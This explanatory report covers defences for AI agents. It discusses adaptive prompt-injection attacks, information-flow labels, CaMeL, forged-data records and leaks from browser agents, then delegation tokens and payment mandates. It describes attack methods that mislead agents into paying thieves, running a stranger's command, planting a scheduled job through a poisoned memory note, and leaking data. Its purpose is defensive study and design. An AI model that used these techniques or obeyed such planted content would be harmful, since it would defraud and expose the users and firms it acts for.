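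The purchasing agent has this weakness if it can read every supplier's prices and also write to suppliers. An email to one supplier could contain a competitor's price list and still pass a check on the recipient's address. The firm can start a separate agent for each supplier, with access only to that supplier's records, so that no agent has a competitor's prices to reveal.

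## Keeping outside text from steering an AI agent

Using a separate agent for each supplier protects other suppliers' prices, but each agent still decides what to do by reading its supplier's email. A misleading email can cause the agent to misuse any permissions it has. Developers have tried to prevent this by removing hidden instructions before the model reads them, by training or telling the model to ignore them, and by restricting what outside text can influence.

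### Filters and adaptive attacks

A filter removes anything in incoming text that looks like an instruction to the agent. This requires judging content, so an attacker can get past the filter by wording the instruction differently. Spotlighting marks some of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both have the same weakness because the model still has to interpret what it reads.

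Developers usually test such defences on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. The attacks broke all 12, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the attacks is a search that tries candidate texts on the defended model, has a language model rewrite the most successful ones, and repeats. It beat both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching more than 95% of the time, while fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time.

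Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from getting a model to break its own rules, which is a different problem from prompt injection. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and knew how each defence worked. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, not how often an ordinary criminal would. They weren't surprising, because Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

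Attackers can also keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the agent's conversation with the user, which real attackers usually can't. But attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the contest, so a low success rate gives an agent little protection against repeated attempts, as with an account recovery desk. The contest is now a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

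*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent has and can observe only how often an attack works. A language model then gets six attempts to improve the attack text. The tests mainly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks, such as paying bills, while some of the data it reads contains an attack.

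One of the defences, PIGuard, scores each sentence and removes the suspicious ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. It also removed so much legitimate text that the agent completed only 43.9% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 66.7% without the filter.

One of the adapted attacks closely resembles the supplier's email. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed version, the bill's text contained orders for the agent, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adapted version added a small fee and an ordinary-looking notice of new payment details. PIGuard left these additions unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

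Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more of the task open, so an instruction like "pay invoice 432" is probably safer than "deal with this email". With PIGuard in place, 17.3% of the adapted attacks succeeded when the user had specified the whole task, and 31.1% when the agent had to find details such as the amount in outside content. When the user told the agent to do whatever some document said, 54.2% succeeded, although that figure comes from only four tasks.

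### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control doesn't try to recognize attacks. Each piece of data carries a label that records its sources, and software checks the label before the data can affect anything important. The main rule is that an output carries the union of its inputs' labels:

L(output) = L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input n)

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published this approach in 1976, and *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) applies it to AI agents. If the manager's request is labeled {manager} and an email is labeled {supplier}, a summary the agent writes after reading both is labeled {manager, supplier}. The firm can then require that the account number in a payment come only from its own records. Labels can also protect secrets, because any summary of a staff-only price list is also labeled staff-only.

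The rule is deliberately conservative. The email may not have affected the model's summary at all, but nobody can reliably check that, so the summary keeps the supplier's label.

This pessimistic assumption makes labels spread. Everything an agent writes after reading an email carries that email's label, so after forty emails its work carries the labels of forty senders. If the firm bars outsiders from influencing payments, the agent soon can't pay anyone. Secrecy labels accumulate in the same way, until the agent can't write to anyone outside the firm.

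Deleting the labels at the end of each day would be dangerous, because many agents keep notes. In an example from Maloyan and Namiot, an attacker emails an agent a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address, and the agent saves a note about it. Days later, with no further message from the attacker, the agent's owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.

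Maloyan and Namiot ran 20 trials of this situation with markers around the saved note and a security warning to the model. In 19 of them, the model still created the job with the attacker's address. They propose a provenance gate, a reference monitor outside the model that checks the labels of everything that contributed to an action. In a simulated run, the gate blocked the job because the note still carried the emailer's label. The gate is only partly implemented, and they haven't yet measured how it performs in everyday use.

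Any practical system needs controlled exceptions. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the owner can approve one exact action, including its destination, through a separate channel that the model can't write to. Each approval works only once.

Another kind of exception reclassifies data as trusted. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions hidden inside images, such as the logo in an email signature. In its system, the software layer that handles all tool calls signs an "untrusted" label for the hidden text as soon as a tool extracts it. The layer also keeps its own record of what each agent has been exposed to, because a compromised agent could present a genuine label that belongs to other, harmless data.

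Yocam and colleagues tried 24 attacks. A keyword scanner let 62.5% of them succeed, while the labels stopped them all. At first the labels also blocked a third of the legitimate tasks. Adding a logged procedure for reclassifying data let the agents complete every legitimate task and still stopped every attack. The test was small, and the reliability of such a procedure depends on the check behind it.

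### A planner that never reads the email

Labels spread less if the model that makes the decisions never reads outside text. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is based on this idea, which Willison had proposed earlier in a simpler form. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program.
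2. The program calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the planning model can't see.
3. If a result needs interpreting, the program passes it to a second model, the quarantined reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount on a bill.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the firm's policies before every tool call.

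An injected instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. But the email can still supply false values. If the program says to pay the account named in the bill, and the bill names a thief's account, the program will pay the thief. Only a policy in step 4 can prevent that, for example by requiring the account number to come from the supplier file.

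An email can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs. Suppose the program pays a bill at once if the reader considers it urgent and otherwise waits. The sender can then trigger immediate payment by writing "urgent", although neither branch contains anything the sender wrote.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to decide how to handle data before seeing it, which is difficult if the next step depends on what the data contains. For example, if a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the model can plan almost nothing in advance.

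### Forged data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that don't need the agent to obey an instruction. Software typically gives an agent its emails as records with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail system fills in the sender, but whoever writes the email controls the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of a second record that names a trusted colleague as the sender.

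An ordinary program that follows the format's rules exactly will treat all of this as the body of one email, but a language model may read it as two emails. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. In tests on six models with JSON, a common data format, between 31% and 43% of the attacks worked even though the attackers' punctuation marks weren't valid separators.

The same trick worked on several commercial products. A developer might tell a coding agent to apply only fixes suggested by a project's maintainer. Choi and colleagues posted a comment from a stranger that contained a fake second comment from a maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the fake comment as real and ran the stranger's command. In another attack, text in a product review imitated a "read more" button but used the internal number of the real "buy now" button. An agent trying to read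 more reviews bought the product instead.

Choi and colleagues then compared defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran 935 existing attacks that inject instructions and 108 new ones that forge data. The injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, whichever defence was in place. The forged data did much better:

| Defence | What it does | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
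|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the reader | 25.0% |
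| CaMeL with normal policies | Also checks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules that a model writes | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks influence through the choice of branch | 0% |

The 935 attacks were a fixed set, and only 0.2% of them succeeded even against the agent with no added defence, so the 0.7% doesn't mean that injected instructions are a solved problem. Adaptive versions of the attacks would probably do better.

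The scanner was useless against forged data because it looks for instructions and the data contained none. AlignmentCheck had a similar problem because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, only with false information.

When CaMeL ran without policies, the quarantined reader took wrong values from the forged records, and the planner's program used them. The normal policies should have caught many of these attacks, but they stopped only two more out of 108. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug. When the reader extracted a value from a tool's output, the software dropped the value's label, so data from an outsider passed the policy check. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

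Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but when nobody was attacking, the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% without added defences.

The random tags were a low-overhead, partial defence. The attacker can't predict the tag, so a forged field has the wrong name. This works when the agent needs one particular field, but less well when it processes a whole list, such as a month's transactions to add up, because it tends to include the fake entry despite the wrong tag. With this defence the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks.

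A source label proves nothing if the model reads it as ordinary text. In these attacks the real sender field was correct. The mistake was letting the model work out which words were the sender field and which were the message. Telling the purchasing agent to trust only emails from listed senders therefore isn't enough. Ordinary code should take the sender from the mail server's record, store it where the text of an email can't imitate it, and compare it with the list.

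### How much usefulness security costs

Ma and colleagues measured security and usefulness for ten defences and five models. These are some of their AgentDojo results for two of the models. "Tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and "attacks" is the share of adapted attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks |
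|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

In DRIFT, a model plans the agent's steps and checks whether the agent keeps to them. ROPE tracks the origin of only the most sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks an action if any of those values came from untrusted content.

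CaMeL was the most secure choice for GPT-4o-mini, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was no more secure than Progent or ROPE and much less useful. Attacks got past CaMeL only in the travel tasks, not in those involving banking or the workplace chat program Slack.

When a model already resists most attacks, a defence can stop few more while greatly reducing the number of tasks the model completes. With no defence, 1.8% of the adapted attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 70.2% of its tasks. With CaMeL, those figures fell to 0.5% and 40.4%. That trade-off is not worthwhile for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it could be if a single successful attack would empty the firm's account.

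Small differences in these figures don't mean much, because there were only 57 tasks and each is worth 1.8 percentage points. Ma and several colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful. They write that Progent and ROPE reduce usefulness by at most 7 points. That is about right for the three models in their main results, but their full table shows losses of more than 10 points for Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and for ROPE with GPT-5.4-mini.

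How many tasks an agent can still complete under a defence also depends heavily on the kind of task. On a second benchmark, with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% with no defence, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL there because someone would have had to write extensive policies first. In an earlier test they cite on the same benchmark, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it didn't complete any tasks either. On another set of tasks, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that attacks on CaMeL succeeded between 1.0% and 1.7% of the time, but that it completed only 13.3% of its tasks even without an attack. A low attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a defence is useful, because an agent that does nothing would also have one.

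For a purchasing agent, it seems best to check a few dangerous values strictly rather than try to control every influence. ROPE's banking results support this. With ROPE, none of the 144 banking attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, and the agent completed eight of the 16 banking tasks instead of nine. In Slack, however, 11.4% of the adapted attacks on the same model succeeded, so the approach depends on picking the right values to check.

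### Agents that pass messages to each other

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took requests from the user, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

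The coordinator and the database agent both followed their original plans, but the coordinator put the summary, with its hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the coordinator as its user, so it read the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request. The messaging agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They fix it by splitting each request one agent sends another into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which keeps its labels and which the planner can't see. The software refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output.

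The test covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none when the agents also used the two-part requests. The attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. CaMeL also ran without policies on data, so the test doesn't show whether the system would stop a forged account number.

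Stronger models lost less usefulness. In a separate test with 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. If this pattern continues, designs like CaMeL may become practical for more jobs.

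Even if a firm uses a separate agent for each supplier, an instruction in one supplier's email could still reach the agent that handles another supplier's records if a coordinating agent passes text between the agents.

### Agents in a web browser

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data. An agent built into the browser can undo this protection, because it reads many sites and acts on them while the user is logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to give the agent two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones.

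Suppose a user asks the agent to read recipes on one site and order the ingredients from another. The recipe site could be in the read-only set and the shop in the read-writable set. If a comment under a recipe tells the agent to open the user's email, Chrome won't let the agent use the mail site unless a separate check first adds that site to one of the sets.

Parts of the design are fixed rules, and in other parts a model judges:

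| Part of the design | What decides |
|---|---|
| Hiding content from origins outside the sets | A fixed rule |
| Adding an origin to a set | A model judges whether it is relevant to the task |
| Approving each action | A separate model judges whether it serves the user's goal |
| Opening a web address that the agent has composed | A fixed rule allows only known, public addresses |
| Asking the user before visiting a bank or medical site | A fixed list of sensitive sites |
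| Asking the user before a purchase or message | At least partly a model, which has to recognize such actions |
| Scanning pages for injected instructions | A model |

The models that approve origins and actions don't read web pages. The one that approves actions receives only a short description of each, so an attacker can't address it directly and must instead get the main agent to propose an action that looks relevant. This is harder than fooling the agent alone, but the fake "read more" button might work, since clicking a button on the shop's own page could easily seem relevant. The origin sets wouldn't help there because everything happens on one site.

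When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still presents the limit on origins as one of Chrome's main protections and writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. But Parker had written that the agent "will try to pause".

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* shows what can happen without such limits. The security company attacked several unnamed browsers. In one attack, the user asked the agent to summarize a page, and text on the page made the agent open another site where the user was logged in, read the user's name, and leak it in a web address. A list of approved sites didn't always prevent leaks, because the agent could send data out by looking up made-up subdomains of an approved site.

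Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no model. The browser counts the origins whose content has entered the conversation:

- If there are none, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If there is one, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If there are two or more, the agent may not send any requests.

This is the union rule with a very strict policy. It is much easier to verify than Chrome's design, but it would stop the agent from reading recipes on one site and ordering the ingredients from another. Chrome allows such tasks by trusting a model to judge which sites are relevant.

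Origins are also too coarse for sites that show content from many people. Trail of Bits stole information from a user's Instagram account by sending the user a direct message, which the agent read when asked for a summary. The agent could send the stolen information back through Instagram's chat without leaving the site. Webmail has the same weakness, because a thief's email and the firm's confidential mail share an origin. The purchasing agent therefore needs labels for individual senders.

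### The supplier's email in a labelled system

Suppose the firm combines these ideas, and its manager has given the purchasing agent a standing instruction to process supplier mail. The email about the new bank account would go through the system like this:

1. The mail server checks the sender's domain. Ordinary code then labels the whole message, including attachments, as coming from outside.
2. The planning model has read only the manager's instruction. Its program matches invoices with orders and sends any change of bank details to a clerk.
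3. The quarantined reader fills in a short form with the type of request, the invoice number and the new account number. Each answer inherits the outside label.
4. The form says that this is a change of bank details, so the program creates a task for the clerk.
5. When the 48,000 euros fall due, the program takes the account number from the supplier file and the amount from the purchase order. The payment service accepts these two values only if they come from the firm's own records.
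6. If the clerk and a colleague confirm the change by phone, the clerk enters the new number in the supplier file. This is the controlled exception, and from then on the number counts as the firm's own data.

The thief might add a second, forged message to the email in which the firm's finance director approves the new account. The reader may well believe it and report the approval. This doesn't help the thief, because the report still has the outside label and the payment service wouldn't accept the new number anyway.

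The reader can also make the opposite mistake and classify a genuine change of bank details as an ordinary invoice. The money would then go to the old account, as it does whenever a change is awaiting confirmation.

A system that tracked every influence would block step 5 too, because an invoice from outside caused the payment. The firm has to let outsiders influence when it pays a matched invoice, but not the amount or the account. The worst a thief could do by influencing the timing is get the real supplier paid a few days early.

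## Proving on whose behalf an AI agent acts

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid an invoice and the manager later says she never ordered the payment. The payment log names her for every payment because the agent uses her access token, so an auditor can't tell from the log whether she or the agent ordered this one.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To save time, its developers let it use an existing service account (a login meant for programs) with broad permissions. The agent changes suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Investigators have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough by itself to show clearly what happened.

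AI agents commonly seem to run on shared or borrowed credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people often hand their own passwords to agents because this is the quickest way to get an agent working.

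### Two identities in one token

The usual remedy is delegation, which means giving another party limited authority to act for you in a form that others can check. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An impersonating agent has a token that names only the manager, so every service treats the agent as the manager. A delegation token names both the manager and the agent.

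The agent could get one like this:

1. The manager logs in and receives a token that names her. It can include a "may_act" field, which says that the purchasing agent may act for her.
2. The agent sends her token to the firm's authorization server, along with a second token that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for the manager.
4. It issues a new token for the service that the agent needs to use.

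If the agent leaves out its own token in step 2, the server can issue only an impersonation token. The new token for the purchasing agent might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The manager | Names the person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| act (actor) | Purchasing agent 7 | Names the party making the request |
| aud (audience) | The payment service | Stops other services from accepting the token |
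| scope | Pay invoices | Limits what the agent may do |
| exp (expiry) | Five minutes from now | Limits how long a mistake or theft matters |

The payment service can now apply different rules to the manager and her agent. It might let her change a supplier's bank account but refuse the same request when the "act" field names an agent. With an impersonation token, the service couldn't distinguish her requests from the agent's.

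Short expiry times matter because the exchange doesn't link the two tokens. If the firm cancels the manager's token, the agent's token may remain valid until it expires. One example token in the standard expires after 60 seconds.

Longer delegation chains are harder to handle. If a coordinating agent passes the task to a payment agent, the new token can name the payment agent as the current actor and put the coordinator in a second "act" field inside the first. But under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The firm therefore can't use this second field to refuse payments that passed through an agent it distrusts. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed further standard, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to describe such relationships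 between organizations.

### Tying the token to a key

Anyone who steals a delegation token can still use it if it is a bearer token. Agents make theft more likely because they carry tokens between many tools. NIST also notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in settings files and logs.

A key-bound token works only with a particular private key. One standard method, which NIST recommends considering, is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP):

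1. The agent creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
3. Each time the agent uses the token, it signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the key with the hash in the token, and rejects old or repeated statements.

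A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the statement, but one who controls the agent's computer can make the agent sign it. Device-bound login sessions have the same weakness. The statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains the amount and account number, so protecting those requires another signature.

### Identifying an agent to a website

An agent that visits a public website often has no token from that site. It can announce its name in the request, but any other program can use the same name.

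A signed web request is better evidence. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs selected parts of each request with the matching private key, using the internet standard HTTP Message Signatures. The signature can cover the site's domain, an expiry time and a hash of the request's body. Including the domain prevents a malicious site from forwarding the request to another site, much as origin binding protects a passkey.

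This resembles DKIM for email, because the site learns which organization takes responsibility for the request. It doesn't learn which customer the agent is working for or what that customer asked for, and it may not learn which copy of the agent is calling. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at a recent internet standards meeting discussed how often people confuse a piece of software with one running instance of it. If one copy misbehaves, a site that can recognize only the operator may have to block every copy.

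### A purchase with a payment mandate

Besides proof of identity, a purchase requires evidence for the shop that the customer wanted the goods and evidence for the payment company that she agreed to pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through signed statements of what an agent may do, called mandates.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a certain pair of shoes if the price drops below $100. Suppose her name is Lena and she won't be online when that happens. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

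1. Lena's shopping agent writes two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate describes the goods she wants, and the payment mandate sets conditions such as her budget and which card to use. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her banking app, shows her the conditions. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
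3. When the price drops, the agent assembles an order. The shop signs a description of it, including the price.
4. The agent completes two "closed" mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed description.
5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet that holds Lena's card, receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and whether the payment meets her conditions, then gives the agent a payment credential.
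6. The agent gives the shop the payment credential and the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the hash matches its order and that the order meets Lena's conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If Lena is present when the order is ready, she approves it herself, so the agent doesn't have to sign for her. Whether or not she is present, her bank can ask her for further confirmation, and the shop can require her input if it isn't sure what she wants.

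The two mandates let each company see only part of the purchase. The shop checks the goods, while the wallet checks the payment and sees a hash of the order instead of its contents. The protocol requires the shop's signature to include a random element. Otherwise, identical orders would produce identical hashes, and somebody could compile a table of orders and their hashes to work out what people had bought.

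All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses AI for other parts of the sale, so that a persuasive message from the agent can't raise Lena's budget.

### Who is liable

AP2 lists parties who might be responsible for a wrong purchase, including the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer. It is meant to provide evidence that would help payment networks set liability rules, and leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Ordinary contract and consumer law presumably still applies, but it may not make clear who is liable.

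The signed records would be more useful in some disputes than in others:

| What went wrong | What the records can show |
|---|---|
| The agent paid $140 | Lena's limit was $100, so the wallet should have refused |
| The shop sent the wrong shoes | The shop agreed to send the right ones, but the records can't show what was in the box |
| The agent bought an ugly pair that met every condition | All the checks passed |
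| Lena's son approved the mandate on her unlocked phone | The approval looks like Lena's |

The ugly shoes are the hardest case because Lena signed conditions that allowed them, the agent chose badly, and the shop did nothing wrong. A developer could promise a refund, but the signatures don't require one.

### Attacks on mandates and agent credentials

*AP2 Human-Present* reports a design weakness in how an earlier version of the protocol tied the customer's shopping cart to the payment. If nobody checks that the two belong together, a dishonest agent might combine approval for one cart with payment for another. The report does not describe an actual theft. Version 0.2 puts the hash of the order in both mandates and requires the companies to check it.

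A compromised agent might also try to use the same open mandate twice. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker won't obey that rule. The wallet should therefore record which open mandates it has accepted. If Lena's mandate allows cards from two wallets, those wallets would also need to share their records, or the agent could buy her two pairs of shoes.

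Other attacks affect agent identity more generally. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, lists 12, including these:

- An agent with a certificate for writing and testing code installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its old certificate stays valid.
- Someone replaces a tool with malicious code but keeps the same name and version number.
- A compromised agent issues a helper with a certificate more powerful than its own.
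- Two agents with limited permissions try to combine them to reach something neither may use.

Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete tool list in its certificate. Before each use of a protected resource, software hashes the current list and refuses access if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. Adding a browser to the agent's tools would therefore require new approval. Each helper's certificate must also be more restricted than its parent's, a form of attenuation.

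In tests with 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's system detected seven attack scenarios with no false alarms. Zhou works for a company and tested that company's own design, so independent attackers might find other ways in. For tools whose source code is secret, the hash covers only a public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing the hash. The hash would also stay the same if the supplier's email fooled the agent, because the agent would still have the same tools.

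### What is ready and what is proposed

Organizations can already use much of the basic technology. Token exchange and key-bound tokens are published standards, and Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs short-lived identities, as ready for production. They find that OAuth, the family of standards behind these tokens, handles a single delegation well but not a chain of delegations across several agents.

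NIST began by asking how an agent should prove its authority and how to connect its actions to a person's approval, in a concept paper released in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

NIST drew on those responses in its August post. It recommended giving agents their own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and warned that people who receive too many approval requests will click "allow" without thinking. NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. It plans to conclude the project with a practice guide that includes working examples.

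The project's initial scope covers agents that organizations run themselves and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The project may therefore help the firm manage its purchasing agent, but at first it won't help the firm decide whether to trust an agent that claims to represent the supplier. Consumer agents are also a harder problem, because a shop has little control over them. If Lena gives an agent her password, the shop may not be able to tell whether she or the agent has logged in.

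The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. In a 2026 submission to NIST, the foundation described a mismatch between the detailed control that users and agents expect and what identity systems provide. Otsuka and colleagues credit the foundation with recognizing that impersonation makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, but criticize its proposed approval method because people can't answer requests as fast as agents can make them.

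Several proposals are also competing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. AIMS, submitted to the IETF's working group on program identities (WIMSE), combines existing standards into an architecture for agents, but its security sections were still unfinished in April. Two other proposals are called AAuth. One extends OAuth to agents that deal with users by phone or text message, and the other has agents sign their requests with their own keys. Anyone can submit an internet draft, so a draft's existence doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

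Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework that would give them access to this information.

| Technology or project | Status in late 2026 |
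|---|---|
| Tokens with "sub" and "act" fields | Published standard |
| Key-bound tokens | Published standard |
| SPIFFE identities for programs | Ready for production |
| AP2 | Version 0.2, with sample code; standards work is moving to the FIDO Alliance |
| EMVCo's framework for agent payments | Draft released for comment |
| AIMS, McGuinness's actor profile and both AAuth proposals | Internet drafts |
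| NIST's practice guide | Planned |

A published standard helps only the organizations that use it. In August 2026, for example, US government agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to intelligence official Doug Cossa, whose remarks appear in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Does identity show what the user wanted?

A common objection is that this work addresses the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents "will tell you who’s knocking" but not whether to let them in.

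This is correct about identity by itself. If a forged email persuades the purchasing agent to pay a thief, the agent's key and the manager's authority are still genuine. Otsuka and colleagues add that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying which model is running doesn't show what it will do next.

The objection is weaker against a mandate, because a mandate records some of what the user wanted. Lena's wallet can reject a $140 payment without any information about shoes. The more specific her conditions are, the less it matters whether the agent interpreted her request correctly.

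But, as with any narrow permission, someone first has to turn Lena's wishes into conditions, and in AP2 the shopping agent does this. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants. Suppose she asks for "good running shoes, not too expensive", and a misleading web page leads the agent to conclude that good ones cost $400. The agent may then write a mandate with a $400 limit. If Lena approves it without reading it properly, the wallet will enforce the wrong limit. The protection then depends on what the approval screen shows her and whether she reads it carefully.

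Some wishes, such as "something my sister would like", can't be written as conditions that a program can check. For a $30 gift, it is probably fine to let the agent choose and to rely on the shop's return policy.

Identity remains useful even when it does not reveal intent. If an agent starts making strange purchases, its owner can revoke that agent's key without losing her own access. A shop can also limit how many orders it accepts from one operator.

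### Privacy and the list of accepted agents

An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates the user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent passes on those instructions as evidence of its authority, the airline learns about the medical condition and the interview.

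AP2 reduces this risk by requiring agents to share only the conditions that a company needs to check. A shop selling a flight doesn't need to know the traveller's other conditions. The wallet still records every payment it approves, and those records could reveal a lot over time.

A permanent agent identifier also threatens the user's privacy. If Lena's agent uses the same key at a pharmacy, a dating site and a bank, those companies can link her visits even if none of them knows her name. The agent could use a different key for each site, much as personhood credentials use different pseudonyms, but that makes it harder for sites to warn each other about an abusive agent. Flanagan notes that a service often doesn't need to know who gave an agent its authority, only that the authority is genuine.

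Somebody also has to decide which signatures count. AP2 lets a company rely on the user's own credential or on a "trust list of Agent Providers". In the second case, whoever keeps the list decides whose agents can shop. A new developer's agent might be safe and still be unable to buy anything because the developer isn't on the list.

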